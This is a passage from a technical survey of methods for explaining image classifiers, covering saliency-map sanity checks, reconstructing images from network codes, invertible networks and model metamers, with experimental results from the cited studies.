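The proof assumes that all image patches, treated as vectors, have about the same length, which is only roughly true of photographs. Nie and colleagues corrected an error that Leon Sixt found in the first version. Their experiments agreed with the theory. In a random network with 256 filters, only guided backpropagation produced a recognisable cat. When max pooling was added, the deconvnet did too. Small filters were essential, because a few hundred random filters can cover the possible directions of a small patch but not those of a whole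 image. A network that connected every pixel to 70,000 hidden units gave a worse picture than a convolutional one with 64 filters.

Nie and colleagues' argument is only approximate for trained networks. Trained early filters respond to edges and ignore flat regions, so the method recovers part of the image. They also argue that every unit in the first fully connected layer sends back nearly the same picture, because the weights of two such units had very similar histograms. This is weak evidence, since two units can have the same set of weights in different places.

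The experiments with trained networks are more convincing. For 10,000 ImageNet images, Nie and colleagues picked two random classes and measured the L2 distance between the pictures each method produced for them. In VGG-16, a 16-layer classifier, the average distance was much larger for the gradient than for the other two methods. They also used FGSM to make the network label a panda "busby", a kind of fur hat. The gradient picture changed a lot, but the other two hardly changed despite the new label.

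This seems to contradict Mahendran and Vedaldi, who found that gradient pictures barely changed either. The results probably differ because Mahendran and Vedaldi compared the general appearance of the pictures, while Nie and colleagues compared pixels. Two noisy pictures can have the same blurry outline but differ at almost every pixel. The gradient also varied between classes in a VGG-16 with random weights, which had learned nothing about any class. A picture that explains a decision has to change with the class, but such a change doesn't show that the picture explains the decision, because noise changes too.

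### Randomising the weights and the labels

In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) proposed a simpler test. An explanation of what a network has learned should change if the network loses what it has learned. They replaced the weights of Inception v3, a trained ImageNet classifier, with random ones in 17 stages, from the output down to the first layer. At each stage, they compared the new explanation with the original.

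Adebayo and colleagues found that the gradient picture changed when they randomised the network's layers, but the guided backpropagation picture stayed almost the same even with every layer randomised. They also compared the pictures with the output of an edge detector, a simple program that marks sharp changes in brightness and uses no trained network. The pictures from guided backpropagation and its variants resembled that output most. Adebayo and colleagues did not test the deconvnet.

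In a second test, they shuffled the labels of the training images and trained small networks until the networks had memorised more than 95 percent of the shuffled labels. These networks could only guess the labels of new images. Their guided backpropagation pictures changed somewhat but still highlighted most of a handwritten digit, so a person could easily have mistaken them for sensible explanations.

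People can also miss a change. Some methods multiply the gradient by the pixel values, so their pictures still showed the outline of the bird in the photograph after several stages of randomisation. But the signs of the values in those pictures changed so much that the rank correlation with the original pictures fell to about zero almost as soon as randomisation began.

*Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* reran the weight test in 2021 and found that every method that did not modify the gradient rule was sensitive to randomisation.

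*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) objected that the outcome depends on the data. If a photograph contains one large object, a trained network and a random one may both highlight it. The paper therefore used images with two objects, only one of which determined the label. On pictures of a digit and a shape, for example, one network learned to name the digit and another the shape. Guided backpropagation highlighted the object each network needed, and its pictures clearly differed from those of a random network. Guided backpropagation and the plain gradient both passed this version of the test.

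Guided backpropagation evidently does depend on training, at least in some networks. Nie and colleagues had seen signs of this in VGG-16, where a fully random network reproduced every detail of the photograph and the trained one left out much of the background. The difference came from training the convolutional layers, and randomising the later layers had almost no effect. The two sets of results are compatible if the pictures show what passes through the early layers. That could include the object a network learned to detect, but it would not explain why the network scored one class above another.

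Adding layers can also make the backward signals for different classes nearly the same. In *When Explanations Lie*, Sixt, Granz and Landgraf (2019) proved this for backward rules that multiply the signal by a series of matrices without negative entries. Under certain conditions, the product of these matrices approaches a rank-one matrix, which turns every starting signal into a multiple of the same pattern. Suppose each layer turns (a, b) into (2a + b, a + 2b), and two classes start from (1, 0) and (0, 1). After three layers, their signals are (14, 13) and (13, 14), and each further layer brings their proportions closer together.

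Guided backpropagation can use negative weights, so this proof does not cover it. *Unifying Perplexing Behaviors in Modified BP Attributions through Alignment Perspective* (2025) offers an explanation that does, attributing the insensitivity to how the modified rules align the signal with the input from layer to layer. Changing the weights alters the final picture only if it breaks this alignment.

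### When the weights point the wrong way

Even without rectifiers, reversing a network can produce the wrong pattern. *Learning how to explain neural networks* (Kindermans, Schütt and colleagues, 2017) demonstrates this with a linear model. Suppose a picture has two pixels, x = (y + e, e), where y is the quantity the model should output and e is a disturbance, such as glare, that brightens both pixels equally. The weights (1, −1) subtract the second pixel from the first and recover y exactly. If y is 2 and e is 5, the picture is (7, 5) and the output is 2.

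With no rectifiers, the gradient, the deconvnet and guided backpropagation all give the same pattern, (1, −1). The signal lies along (1, 0), because y affects only the first pixel, and the model uses the second pixel only to remove the glare. The pattern could therefore be mistaken for evidence that the model had detected a bright pixel next to a dark one. If the glare were twice as strong in the second pixel, the right weights would be (1, −0.5), but the signal would still lie along (1, 0).

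The weights still correctly describe how the output responds to changes, because brightening only the second pixel lowers it. They are wrong only when read as the input pattern that caused the activation, which Zeiler and Fergus wanted to show.

Kindermans and colleagues proposed PatternNet, which learns the direction of the signal from data. For a linear unit, it divides the covariance between each input and the unit's output by the variance of the output. If y and e vary independently, this gives (1, 0). For a unit with a rectifier, PatternNet estimates the direction separately for inputs that switch the unit on and inputs that leave it off. It uses these directions in place of the weights during the backward pass.

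To see whether real networks have the same problem, they subtracted the estimated signal from each unit's input in VGG-16 and measured how well the remainder still predicted the unit's output. If the estimate is good, the remainder should predict the output poorly. In the higher layers, the weights were not much better than random directions at removing the predictive information, while the learned directions removed far more of it.

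In another test, Kindermans and colleagues blanked out patches of a photograph, starting with those a method ranked most important. The network's confidence fell fastest when the ranking came from the learned directions. A simpler version that did not separate the two kinds of input did worse than using the weights, so the improvement depends on how the method estimates the signal. PatternNet's pictures also look much like the original photographs. Kindermans and colleagues count this in its favour, but a method that only redrew its input would produce the same resemblance.

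### Semantic Pullbacks

Satkiewicz, Corizzo and Pietroń (2026), in *Pulling Back the Curtain on Deep Networks*, return to the rule at the rectifier. Their method, Semantic Pullbacks, leaves the classifier's forward pass unchanged but replaces the on–off switch in the backward pass with a gradual one. It multiplies the returning signal by

Φ(z/τ)

where z is the forward input to the rectifier, τ sets how gradual the switch is, and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, which rises smoothly from 0 to 1. For the forward inputs (2, −1, 3) and backward signal (−1, 4, 5) used earlier, τ = 1 gives (−0.98, 0.63, 4.99). Unlike the deconvnet and guided backpropagation, this rule preserves negative evidence. It also lets through part of the signal at a rectifier that was only just off.

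The rule allows for the possibility that a slightly different photograph would have switched that rectifier on. If the rectifier's input were normally distributed with mean z and standard deviation τ, it would be positive with probability Φ(z/τ). The rule therefore approximates an average over similar photographs, provided the inputs to different rectifiers vary independently.

Satkiewicz and colleagues compared the methods on ResNet50, a widely used classifier, with 1,000 photographs. The table gives three of their six measures. The first is the similarity between a method's pictures for the correct class and for a random other class, where 1 means identical. The second is the correlation between the importance a method assigns to groups of pixels and the change in score when those pixels are replaced. The third, infidelity, is the average squared error when the picture is used to predict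 such changes. Guided Grad-CAM multiplies guided backpropagation by a coarse map of the regions that matter for the class.

| Method | Similarity between classes | Correlation with score changes | Infidelity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Semantic Pullbacks (basic version) | −0.08 | 0.10 | 65 |
| Gradient | −0.04 | 0.02 | 598 |
| Guided Grad-CAM | 0.42 | 0.04 | 263,000 |
| Deconvnet | 1.00 | 0.01 | 7 billion |

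The deconvnet gave nearly the same picture for both classes, as Nie and colleagues had found with VGG-16. Its very high infidelity is less informative, because infidelity depends on the scale of the values in a picture, and the deconvnet's values were never meant to predict score changes. The correlation does not depend on scale, and Semantic Pullbacks had the highest, but at 0.10 it is still weak.

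The method also ignores the constant terms that networks add to their weighted sums. None of the six measures involves randomising the weights. The method's pictures do, however, change with the class. When Satkiewicz and colleagues altered photographs in five steps, following the direction the method gave for another class, recognisable features of that class appeared in sensible places.

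## Reconstructing an image from one layer's output

The deconvnet relied on switches recorded from the photograph. Mahendran and Vedaldi's 2014 method uses only one layer's code and searches for an image that would produce it. Anything in the resulting picture must therefore come from the code, the image prior or the random starting point.

### Searching for an image with the right code

Write Φ(x) for the code of an image x, and Φ₀ for the code to be inverted. The search solves

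minimise over x: ‖Φ(x) − Φ₀‖² / ‖Φ₀‖² + λR(x)

The first term is the squared L2 distance between the two codes, relative to the size of the target code. R(x) is the image prior, which is large for unnatural images, and λ is its weight.

Mahendran and Vedaldi combined two simple priors. One adds up the sixth powers of the pixel values, which penalises extreme values heavily and ordinary ones hardly at all. The other, total variation, penalises differences between neighbouring pixels. It squares each pixel's differences from the neighbours to its right and below, adds the two squares, raises the sum to the power β/2, and adds up the results over the image.

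The exponent β determines whether sharp or gradual changes in brightness get the smaller penalty. Suppose the brightness along a row of pixels must rise from 0 to 1. With β = 1, a single jump adds 1 to the penalty, and so do ten steps of 0.1. With β = 2, the jump still adds 1 but the ten steps add only 0.1 in total, so the search spreads the change out. With β = 0.5, the ten steps add about 3.2, so the jump has the smaller penalty.

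Photographs contain sharp edges, so values of β below 1 match their statistics best. However, layers that sample the image sparsely leave the pixels between samples almost unconstrained, and with β = 1 the search produced isolated spikes at the sampled points. Setting β to 2 removed the spikes but blurred the edges, so blurred edges in these reconstructions are no evidence that the network has lost them.

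The search starts from random noise and updates the image at each step using a running average of recent gradients of the whole objective. After a few hundred steps, it makes the steps ten times smaller and continues until the image barely changes. Repeating the search gives different images, and the differences between them show which details the layer's output doesn't determine.

### An error measured in the code

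Mahendran and Vedaldi first inverted HOG (histogram of oriented gradients), a hand-designed representation that records the directions of edges in small cells of an image. On 100 ImageNet validation photographs, their method's average error was 28 percent, compared with 66 percent for HOGgle, an earlier method built for HOG. They then inverted all 20 stages of a close copy of AlexNet, counting rectifiers and pooling as separate stages. The error rarely exceeded 20 percent and was 8.5 percent at the last layer, which holds the 1,000 class scores.

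These percentages measure differences between codes, not between pictures. Each is the distance between the reconstruction's code and the original code, divided by the average distance between the codes of two different test photographs. An error of 8.5 percent means that the network gives the reconstruction nearly the same class scores as the photograph, but the two can still look quite different, as they did at the last layer.

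Measuring the error in pixels changes the ranking. In *Inverting Visual Representations with Convolutional Networks* (2015), Dosovitskiy and Brox measured the pixel error between HOG reconstructions and the original photographs, divided by the average distance between two images. HOGgle had an error of 0.61 and the 2014 method 0.63, so the 2014 method's large advantage disappeared. Their own method, trained to reduce this error, reached 0.24. Pixel error is the better measure of how much of a particular photograph a method can recover, while the distance between codes is better for finding out which images a representation maps to similar codes.

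### What survives at each depth

Mahendran and Vedaldi recovered almost the whole photograph from the first few layers of the AlexNet copy. Reconstructions from the later convolutional layers still resembled it but were increasingly fuzzy. Those from the fully connected layers showed arrangements of parts similar but not identical to those in the photograph. One flamingo became several flamingos, or pieces of them, in different places and sizes. Traces of an abstract pattern that belonged to none of the network's classes were also recognisable in reconstructions from every depth.

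Inversion can also be applied to part of a layer's output. AlexNet's early filters form two groups that work separately. Inverting one group's output recovered coarse colour, while inverting the other's recovered fine light and dark detail. Nobody had designed the groups to divide the work this way.

The natural look of the deep reconstructions came largely from the prior. Mahendran and Vedaldi used a total-variation weight 100 times larger for the last eight stages than for the first six. With the smaller weight, the error at all but the last of these eight stages was 10 to 17 percent, compared with 15 to 26 percent with the larger one. The smaller weight produced images that matched the code better but barely resembled anything natural. They chose the larger weight because they wanted pictures that people could interpret, so the pictures they displayed from the deep layers are not the closest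 matches to the code that they found.

### A decoder that predicts the average

Dosovitskiy and Brox replaced the search with a decoder network. They computed AlexNet's codes for the ImageNet training images and trained a separate decoder for each layer to predict the image from the code, minimising the squared difference in pixels. A trained decoder takes about 5 milliseconds per image, compared with 6 seconds for the search.

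Minimising squared error makes the decoder return an average. Suppose two equally likely photographs have the same code, and a certain pixel is 0 in one and 1 in the other. Outputting 0 or 1 for that pixel gives an average squared error of 0.5, while outputting 0.5 always gives 0.25. In general, the decoder with the lowest expected squared error returns the mean of all the natural images that could have produced the code, weighted by how likely each one is. The reconstruction is therefore blurred except where those images agree.

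In a deep network, this average can have a different code from the images that were averaged, so it may not be a pre-image itself. Averaging pre-images does preserve the score of a linear classifier. For the two-pixel classifier with score 2a + b − 4, the pre-images (1, 1) and (0, 3) and their average, (0.5, 2), all score −1.

The decoders recovered the colours of the photograph and the rough positions of its objects from every layer of AlexNet, including the class scores. The earlier search had lost both in the top layers. The two results are compatible because the methods choose from different sets of images. The search accepts any array of pixels with nearly the right code, and total variation penalises no hue or position more than another. The decoder is limited to what is likely in real photographs. An image with the wrong colours can have almost the same code as a photograph, even though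 the code predicts colour well among real photographs.

Dosovitskiy and Brox tested which class scores hold the information needed to reconstruct an image. They changed the hue of a photograph of a red apple to make green and blue versions. AlexNet labelled the red one "pomegranate", the green one "Granny Smith apple" and the blue one "croquet ball", each with at least 93 percent confidence. The decoder recovered the right colour from each set of scores. They then set the five highest scores to zero, and in a separate test they set all the others to zero. The quality of the reconstruction depended mostly on the many low scores. The small probabilities of the other 995 or so classes indicate how much the picture resembles each of them, and many of those classes have typical colours and settings.

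When training changed AlexNet's own weights along with the decoder's, reconstructions from the upper layers became much more accurate, and those from the last convolutional layer were almost perfect. That layer is therefore large enough to hold the picture, and much of the detail missing from ordinary AlexNet codes was lost because training for classification did not require the network to keep it.

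In another test, they replaced every non-zero value in the first fully connected layer with the same positive number. The reconstruction hardly changed, so almost everything the decoder could recover from this layer came from which units were active rather than how active they were.

The decoder has an image prior too, which it learns from its training photographs. Dosovitskiy and Brox computed HOG codes from greyscale images, so the codes contained no colour, but the decoder's reconstructions still had green grass and blue sky. Some people in the reconstructions were grey, and occasionally a colour was wrong. When Dosovitskiy and Brox fed the decoder random codes for AlexNet's fully connected layers, it produced somewhat realistic pictures with no identifiable subject.

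### Sharper pictures with invented detail

Newer methods avoid the blur by generating one possible image instead of the average. In *FeatInv*, Neukirch, Vielhaben and Strodthoff (2025) used a diffusion model, which turns random noise into an image in many small steps. They kept a pretrained diffusion model fixed and trained an additional network to steer it with a classifier's last feature map that still has a spatial layout. They aimed for a natural image with a similar code and did not expect an exact copy of the photograph.

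One experiment generated 10,000 images from the codes of ImageNet validation photographs, then computed the codes of the generated images. The cosine similarity between the original and new codes was 0.40 for ResNet50, 0.61 for ConvNeXt (a newer convolutional network) and 0.57 for SwinV2 (a transformer), where 1 means the codes point in the same direction and 0 means they are unrelated. The classifier's first choice was the same for the generated image as for the photograph in 63 percent of cases for ResNet50, 76 percent for ConvNeXt and 81 percent for SwinV2.

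The label match is weaker evidence than it seems, because the same classifiers recognised the class in 68, 71 and 72 percent of the pictures when Neukirch and colleagues gave the generator only the class name and no code. A good generator can therefore make an image that gets the right label without reproducing anything else about the photograph. The similarity of the codes is more informative. For ResNet50 it is 0.40, so the images are only loose approximations to pre-images.

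*Conditioning Source and Velocity* (Perera, Merlos and colleagues, 2026) gave the code more influence over the generator. A first network estimates the average image for a code and the uncertainty in each part of that image. The method draws a random starting point from this estimate, and a second network, which also receives the code, moves it step by step towards a realistic image. Perera and colleagues trained this method and several earlier ones on the same 68,410 ImageNet images. The table shows results for ConvNeXt. In theory, one pass through the second network returns roughly the average image, while 20 passes return one possible image.

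| Method | Pixel accuracy (higher is better) | Visible difference from the photograph | Lack of realism | Distance between codes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perera and colleagues, 1 pass | 21.9 | 0.42 | 50.8 | 0.105 |
| Perera and colleagues, 20 passes | 20.8 | 0.17 | 4.2 | 0.052 |
| Neukirch and colleagues, retrained | 15.2 | 0.35 | 8.7 | 0.073 |

The blurry average has the most accurate pixels, but its code is twice as far from the original code as the sharp image's code is. An image with invented detail can therefore be the better inversion, provided the network would encode the invented detail the same way as the real detail.

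Perera and colleagues also used an automatic measure of picture quality that doesn't require comparison with the original. The retrained diffusion model scored highest on it for all five networks tested, even though its pictures differed more from the photographs than those made by Perera and colleagues' own method. In another experiment, they compressed ConvNeXt's codes heavily, which lowered the classifier's accuracy by only 0.8 percentage points. Pixel accuracy fell from 20.8 to 16.8, but the pictures remained far more realistic than the blurry averages. Realism therefore gives little indication of how much the code contributed.

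### Telling the code from the generator

One way to separate details determined by the code from those added by the generator is to keep the code fixed and change the random starting point. If a detail differs between the resulting images, the code did not determine it. A detail that stays the same may still come from the generator. For example, a decoder that always makes grass green will do so even when the code contains no colour information.

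The opposite test keeps the random numbers fixed and changes the code. Neukirch and colleagues split the code of a photograph of an indigo bunting, a small bird, into components. They reduced one component to a quarter of its strength and generated images from the original and altered codes with the same random numbers. They repeated this with five sets of random numbers and took the median difference at each pixel. Reducing one component mainly changed the bird's head and breast, while reducing others changed the sky or the branches. Only the code differed within each pair, so it must have caused the change in the picture. But there may be no photograph that produces the altered code, and Neukirch and colleagues acknowledge that they could not detect this.

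A researcher can also deliberately remove information from the code. HOG codes should not contain absolute brightness, yet Dosovitskiy and Brox found that their decoder reproduced dark regions as dark. To check whether the codes still contained some brightness information, they multiplied the image's pixel values by 10 or by 0.1 before computing the codes. The reconstruction hardly changed, so the decoder must have been inferring brightness from the pattern of edges.

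*Adjoint Inversion Reveals Holographic Superposition and Destructive Interference in CNN Classifiers* (2026) uses an untrained version of its inversion method as a control. In a test of a vision transformer on 185 pet photographs, the trained version's images had a correlation of 0.217 with the originals, compared with 0.009 for the untrained version's. The untrained version's images had almost as much contrast, so visible structure alone did not show that the method had recovered anything.

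### What transformers keep

A vision transformer cuts an image into square patches, represents each patch as a list of numbers, and repeatedly mixes information between patches. A common version turns a 224 by 224 pixel image into 14 by 14 patches with 768 numbers each. The total is 150,528 numbers, the same as in the original image with three color values per pixel, so the network does not have to discard any information to fit the image into this representation.

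How much of an image a network's output preserves depends on how the network was trained. In *Image Reconstruction as a Tool for Feature Analysis*, Allakhverdov, Tarasov and colleagues (2025) trained decoders to reconstruct images from the outputs of SigLIP and SigLIP2, two families of transformers with the same architecture. SigLIP was trained only to match images with their captions, while SigLIP2 was also trained on other tasks, including writing captions and predicting hidden parts of images. Reconstructions from SigLIP2 were better at all four resolutions tested. The researchers attribute this to the extra tasks, though SigLIP2 was also trained on captions in many languages and SigLIP only on English ones.

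They also edited colour within the code. From 1,024 photographs, they calculated a single matrix that maps each patch's code to the code it would have if red and blue were swapped. When they applied the matrix to the codes of new photographs, the decoder reconstructed them with red and blue swapped. The decoder was trained only on ordinary photographs, so if it had been inferring colours from the content, it should have kept giving objects their usual ones. This is good evidence that the codes themselves contain colour.

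Other transformers discard colour information. In *Understanding Transformer-Based Vision Models via Modular Feature Inversion*, Rathjens, Reyhanian and colleagues (2024) compared a standard vision transformer, ViT, with DETR, a network that finds and labels objects. They recoloured objects in photographs, then reconstructed the images from the outputs of layers at several depths. The new colours were still visible in reconstructions from ViT's last layer. In those from DETR's later stages, a stop sign recoloured green came back red, and a grey giraffe came back yellow.

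Rathjens and colleagues then tested the networks directly by recolouring whole images, which lowered ViT's accuracy but did not affect DETR's. The comparison is rough because the networks were performing different tasks, but it supports the interpretation of the reconstructed images.

In reconstructions from DETR's later stages, a person who wore a tie in the original image appeared to be wearing a suit. Rathjens and colleagues suggest that DETR has learned which things tend to appear together. But the inverse networks were trained on similar photographs, so the suit could have come from them instead.

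The inverse networks trained by Rathjens and colleagues also show how much the decoder's design affects the result. The usual approach trains one decoder to go from a layer to the pixels, but they trained a separate inverse for each part of the network and ran these in sequence. Given the same codes from DETR's later stages, the single decoder filled gaps with grey, which kept the pixel error low, while the chain filled them with plausible objects and stronger colours.

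A failed inversion is equally ambiguous. *Readout Representation* (2025) inverted two large transformers by adjusting an image-generating network until the code of its output matched that of the original image. The method was unstable for CLIP, a model trained to match images with text, and often produced a single flat colour. Allakhverdov and colleagues reconstructed images from smaller CLIP models with trained decoders, so this failure does not mean that CLIP's codes contain no information about the image.

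### Inverting a label

A related technique, activation maximisation, searches for an input that maximises a chosen unit's activation or a class score. It shows what the unit responds to in general, unlike inverting a layer's output, which shows what the network has kept from one particular image.

The generator of Suhail and Sethi comes between the two, because it starts from a desired class output instead of a photograph's code. They found that a generator given only the label tended to produce the same image repeatedly, so they gave it a random list of class probabilities, with the highest one marking the desired label. They trained it with three penalties. One applies when the classifier's output differs from the requested probabilities, another when it differs from the label, and the third when the classifier's features for different generated images are too similar.

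None of these penalties compares the output with real images, so the generator learns no prior over natural images. This removes one source of invented content but leaves little to keep the outputs close to the data manifold. Suhail and Sethi showed samples for four small-image datasets but reported no measurements.

Methods for newer networks sometimes use a prior from another network. *Patch Rebirth* (2025), which inverts classes of vision transformers, makes its visualisations clearer by using batch normalisation, a way of standardising activations, borrowed from convolutional networks. Some of that clarity may therefore come from the convolutional networks rather than the transformer being studied.

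### Adding a mask and a class

Inverting a layer shows what the network has kept, including things it may never use. Du, Liu and colleagues (2018), in *Towards Explanation of DNN-based Prediction with Guided Feature Inversion*, tried to connect inversion to a particular decision. Their method does not invent an image. It blends the photograph x with a blurred copy p, using a mask m with a value between 0 and 1 at each pixel:

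kept image = m·x + (1 − m)·p

The mask m keeps the photograph sharp where it is 1 and leaves only the blur where it is 0. The method searches for a mask that keeps as little of the photograph as possible while leaving the network's code almost unchanged. Without the requirement to keep little, the best mask would keep the whole photograph.

Du and colleagues built the mask from the network's own feature maps, because a search that could set each pixel freely might find scattered specks that exploit the network's weaknesses. For VGG-19, a 19-layer classifier, they took a weighted sum of 512 maps from the last convolutional layer, each 14 by 14 values, and enlarged it to the size of the photograph. The search adjusts only the 512 weights, with a penalty that pushes most of them to zero.

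The first stage takes ten steps and highlights all the prominent objects, whatever their class. The second stage starts from that mask and takes 70 more steps, now raising the probability of a chosen class for the kept image and lowering it for the reverse blend, in which the highlighted region is blurred and the rest is sharp. In a photograph of an elephant and a zebra, the first stage highlighted both animals. The second could pick out either one, even though the network gave "zebra" a probability of only 0.2 percent.

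The second objective drops the distance between codes. Inversion supplies only the initial mask, and the class probability determines how the mask changes after that. The final map is therefore more directly connected to the decision than a reconstruction is, but it is unclear how much inversion contributes.

Du and colleagues tested the maps mainly by checking whether they located objects:

- On ImageNet's validation images, they drew a box around the highlighted region and counted an error if it overlapped too little with a hand-drawn box. Their error was 38.2 percent, compared with 41.7 percent for the plain gradient and 36.9 percent for the best competitor, which uses a separately trained network.
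- On 4,952 photographs that could contain several kinds of object, they checked whether the map's highest point lay on the right one. It did in 54.7 percent of cases, compared with 55.0 percent for Grad-CAM, a standard method for mapping important regions, and 48.3 percent for always choosing the centre.
- On 5,000 photographs with hand-marked foreground objects, the first stage alone did slightly better than two of the six specialised programs they compared it with.

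All three tests give a map a higher score for covering the object that people marked. If a network recognises polar bears by the snow, a faithful map would highlight the snow and fail the tests.

Du and colleagues also tested their method on one adversarial example. A small perturbation changed the network's prediction for a photograph from "trailer truck" to "container ship", but the map for "trailer truck" still covered the truck. They took this as a sign that the method is robust. However, the map was made for a label the network no longer predicted, so it could not explain why the network now predicted "container ship". The mask, enlarged from 14 by 14 values, is also too coarse to separate the faint perturbation from the truck beneath it.

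## Different images that a network treats as the same

Inversion could separate an elephant from a zebra only after Du and colleagues added a class probability to their search. If the strong version of the inversion view were right, an accurate enough reconstruction would explain the decision without that addition. Some networks have an exact inverse, which makes them a good test of the strong view because no other method could recover more of the image.

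### Networks with an exact inverse

Jacobsen, Smeulders and Oyallon (2018), in *i-RevNet*, built an image classifier that loses no information until its last few operations. Each block of the network splits its input into two halves, a and b, and outputs

b and a + F(b)

where F is a short stack of ordinary convolutional layers. To undo the block, a program reads off b, computes F(b) again and subtracts it. If a is 3, b is 5 and F squares its input, the block outputs 5 and 28, and 28 − 25 gives back the 3. The program never has to invert F, so it doesn't matter if F itself destroys information. Where other networks shrink the grid by max pooling, the i-RevNet moves neighbouring values into separate channels and keeps them all. After the last block, it averages over positions and computes 1,000 class scores, and only there does it lose anything.

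The version with an exact inverse misclassified 26.7 percent of ImageNet validation images, compared with 24.7 percent for a ResNet50 with about as many weights. A much larger version, which also kept all the information, matched ResNet50. These results show that a classifier doesn't have to gradually discard the irrelevant parts of an image, although many researchers had believed that classifiers work this way.

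The subtraction works for any F, so apart from rounding errors the inverse returns the input even if the weights are random. If F always returned zero, each block would just swap its two halves, and the whole network would only rearrange pixels. It would reconstruct every image perfectly without having learned anything about any class, so a perfect reconstruction cannot by itself explain a decision. The trained i-RevNet also recovered 10,000 images of pure noise with an average error of five millionths of the image's length, compared with three millionths for photographs.

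Classifying an image takes much less information from the network's last layer than recovering the image, which requires all 150,528 of the layer's numbers. Jacobsen and colleagues averaged the layer's values over positions and trained simple classifiers on the averages to tell 100 ImageNet classes apart. Accuracy barely fell until they kept fewer than about 200 directions.

Common language models have a similar property without being designed for it. *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* (2025) proves that, except for vanishingly rare settings of the weights, different texts produce different hidden states, which are the language model's counterpart of a layer's code. It also gives an algorithm that recovers the exact text from the hidden states. Each hidden state depends only on the text up to that position, so the algorithm can recover the text one word at a time, trying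 every candidate for the next word until the hidden state matches. The proof covers untrained models with random weights as well as trained ones. Recovering a prompt this way shows that the hidden states retain every word of it, but not which words influenced the answer.

### Keeping the class scores and changing everything else

An invertible network also lets a researcher separate the numbers that determine the label from the others. Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues (2018), in *Excessive Invariance Causes Adversarial Vulnerability*, simplified the end of such a network so that its class scores are some of the numbers in its last layer, ten for MNIST digits and 1,000 for ImageNet. The remaining numbers don't affect the label, but inverting the network to recover the image requires them.

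The researchers combined the class scores from one image with the network's remaining outputs from another, then ran the network backwards to get a new image. The same can be done with the two-pixel classifier with score 2a + b − 4, which becomes invertible if it also outputs b, the right-hand pixel. The picture (1, 1) has a score of −1, and (1, 3) has a score of 1 and a b of 3. Running the classifier backwards from a score of −1 and a b of 3 gives the picture (0, 3).

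Jacobsen and colleagues combined the class scores of one real image with the remaining numbers from a second. The result looked like the second image, sometimes with coloured blemishes, but all 1,000 class probabilities were exactly those of the first. They could attach almost any content to any set of scores this way. The network was a reasonable classifier for its time, with an ImageNet error of 29.5 percent, close to VGG-19's 28.7 percent. The researchers got the same effect on ResNet152, which has no exact inverse, by using gradients to adjust one image until its scores nearly matched another's.

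Jacobsen and colleagues use the term "invariance-based adversarial example" for an altered image that a person would put in a different class but for which the network's output stays the same. An ordinary adversarial example changes the output but not the class. They therefore describe two complementary weaknesses, in that the network is too sensitive to changes that don't affect the class and not sensitive enough to changes that do.

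The same picture can fit both descriptions, as they acknowledge. Suppose a mixed image looks like a dog but has the scores of a cat photograph. Its content differs from the cat photograph's, although the scores are the same. It also has the content of the dog photograph with different scores, which makes it an ordinary adversarial example with no limit on the size of the change. The mixed images alone cannot show that the network's scores are insensitive to dogs, because the scores do respond to dogs in most real photographs. Mixing also breaks the usual link between the scores and the other numbers, so the resulting images may lie off the data manifold.

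A test on unaltered digits avoids this problem. Jacobsen and colleagues trained a separate classifier on only the numbers that the MNIST network ignores. It misclassified 0.34 percent of test digits, while the network's own scores misclassified 0.39 percent. The difference of about five digits in 10,000 is too small to matter, so the ignored numbers were as good a guide to the digit as the scores. A clear 7 recovered from the last layer could therefore have come from information that played no part in the decision.

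Jacobsen and colleagues attribute the problem to the standard training objective, which rewards the network for predicting the label but not for using more cues once a few predict it well. They add a second classifier, trained to predict the label from the ignored numbers, and train the network to increase that classifier's error. On MNIST, the second classifier's error rose to 27.7 percent, while the network's own error stayed at 0.38 percent. After this training, swapping the ignored numbers changed a digit's style but not which digit it was.

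They also added shortcut features to the digit images. In one set, the position of a single extra pixel revealed the class. In another, each class had its own type of background texture. All the networks learned their training sets almost perfectly. For the test, the researchers removed the pixel or paired the textures with digits at random.

| Network | Error without the added pixel | Error with random textures |
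|---|---|---|
| ResNet, ordinary training | 73.8% | 87.8% |
| Invertible network, ordinary training | 57.1% | 73.7% |
| Invertible network, new objective | 34.7% | 60.0% |

The last layer of the invertible network with ordinary training held the complete shape of every digit, and inverting that layer would have shown it. Yet the network misclassified more than half the digits when a single pixel was missing. The new training objective reduced the errors, but the error rate remained high for such an easy dataset.

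### Metamers for machines

Most networks have no exact inverse, but a search can find different images with nearly the same internal representation. In research on human vision, metamers are stimuli that differ physically but look identical, such as two mixtures of light that appear as the same yellow. A model metamer is an image that a network represents almost exactly as it represents another, though the two may look different to people. Feather, Durango and colleagues (2019) found in *Metamers of neural networks reveal divergence from human perceptual systems* that people could recognise metamers from a network's early layers but not from its deeper ones.

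Feather, Leclerc and colleagues (2023) repeated this on a larger scale in *Model metamers reveal divergent invariances between biological and artificial neural networks*. For each of 400 photographs and each layer they studied, they started from random noise and adjusted it over 24,000 steps until its code at that layer nearly matched the photograph's. They used no image prior, because it would have hidden any difference between the network and human vision. They kept the resulting image, called a metamer, only if its code matched the photograph's better than the codes of random pairs of images matched each other and the network gave it the same label as the photograph. A good match at one layer carries over to all later layers.

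Participants saw each picture for 0.3 seconds and chose one of 16 categories, so guessing would be right about 6 percent of the time. Metamers from early layers looked much like the original photographs, and people recognised them. For all ten ordinary networks, people did worse on metamers from deeper layers and were close to guessing on those from the last layers, many of which looked like noise. Their answers for these pictures had no consistent pattern. The networks recognised their own metamers as well as they did photographs.

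Feather and colleagues tested several likely explanations for why people struggle to recognise late-layer metamers. Five of the ten networks were trained on larger datasets, and others were trained without labels or on images altered to make texture less useful. People could barely recognise the late-layer metamers from any of them. Metamers from two speech-recognition networks sounded like noise.

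In these experiments, a late layer gives nearly the same code to a photograph and to something unrecognisable. We can't infer from this how common recognisable images are among all those with that code, because the search may be more likely to find some than others. Passing the test would also prove little, because, as Feather and colleagues point out, a model that copied its input would pass. Every block of an i-RevNet with random weights would also pass, because only the original image has exactly the right code.

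When Feather and colleagues showed late-layer metamers from an ordinary ResNet50 to other networks, those networks, like people, generally failed to recognise them. Across 219 layers from many networks, the metamers that people recognised were largely the ones that other networks recognised. The researchers conclude that each network ignores many differences between images that other networks do not ignore, and that the task does not require this. People might have such peculiarities too, but nobody can check, because making a metamer requires access to the system's internal activity. Some changes to the networks reduced these peculiarities, so they aren't an unavoidable feature of recognition.

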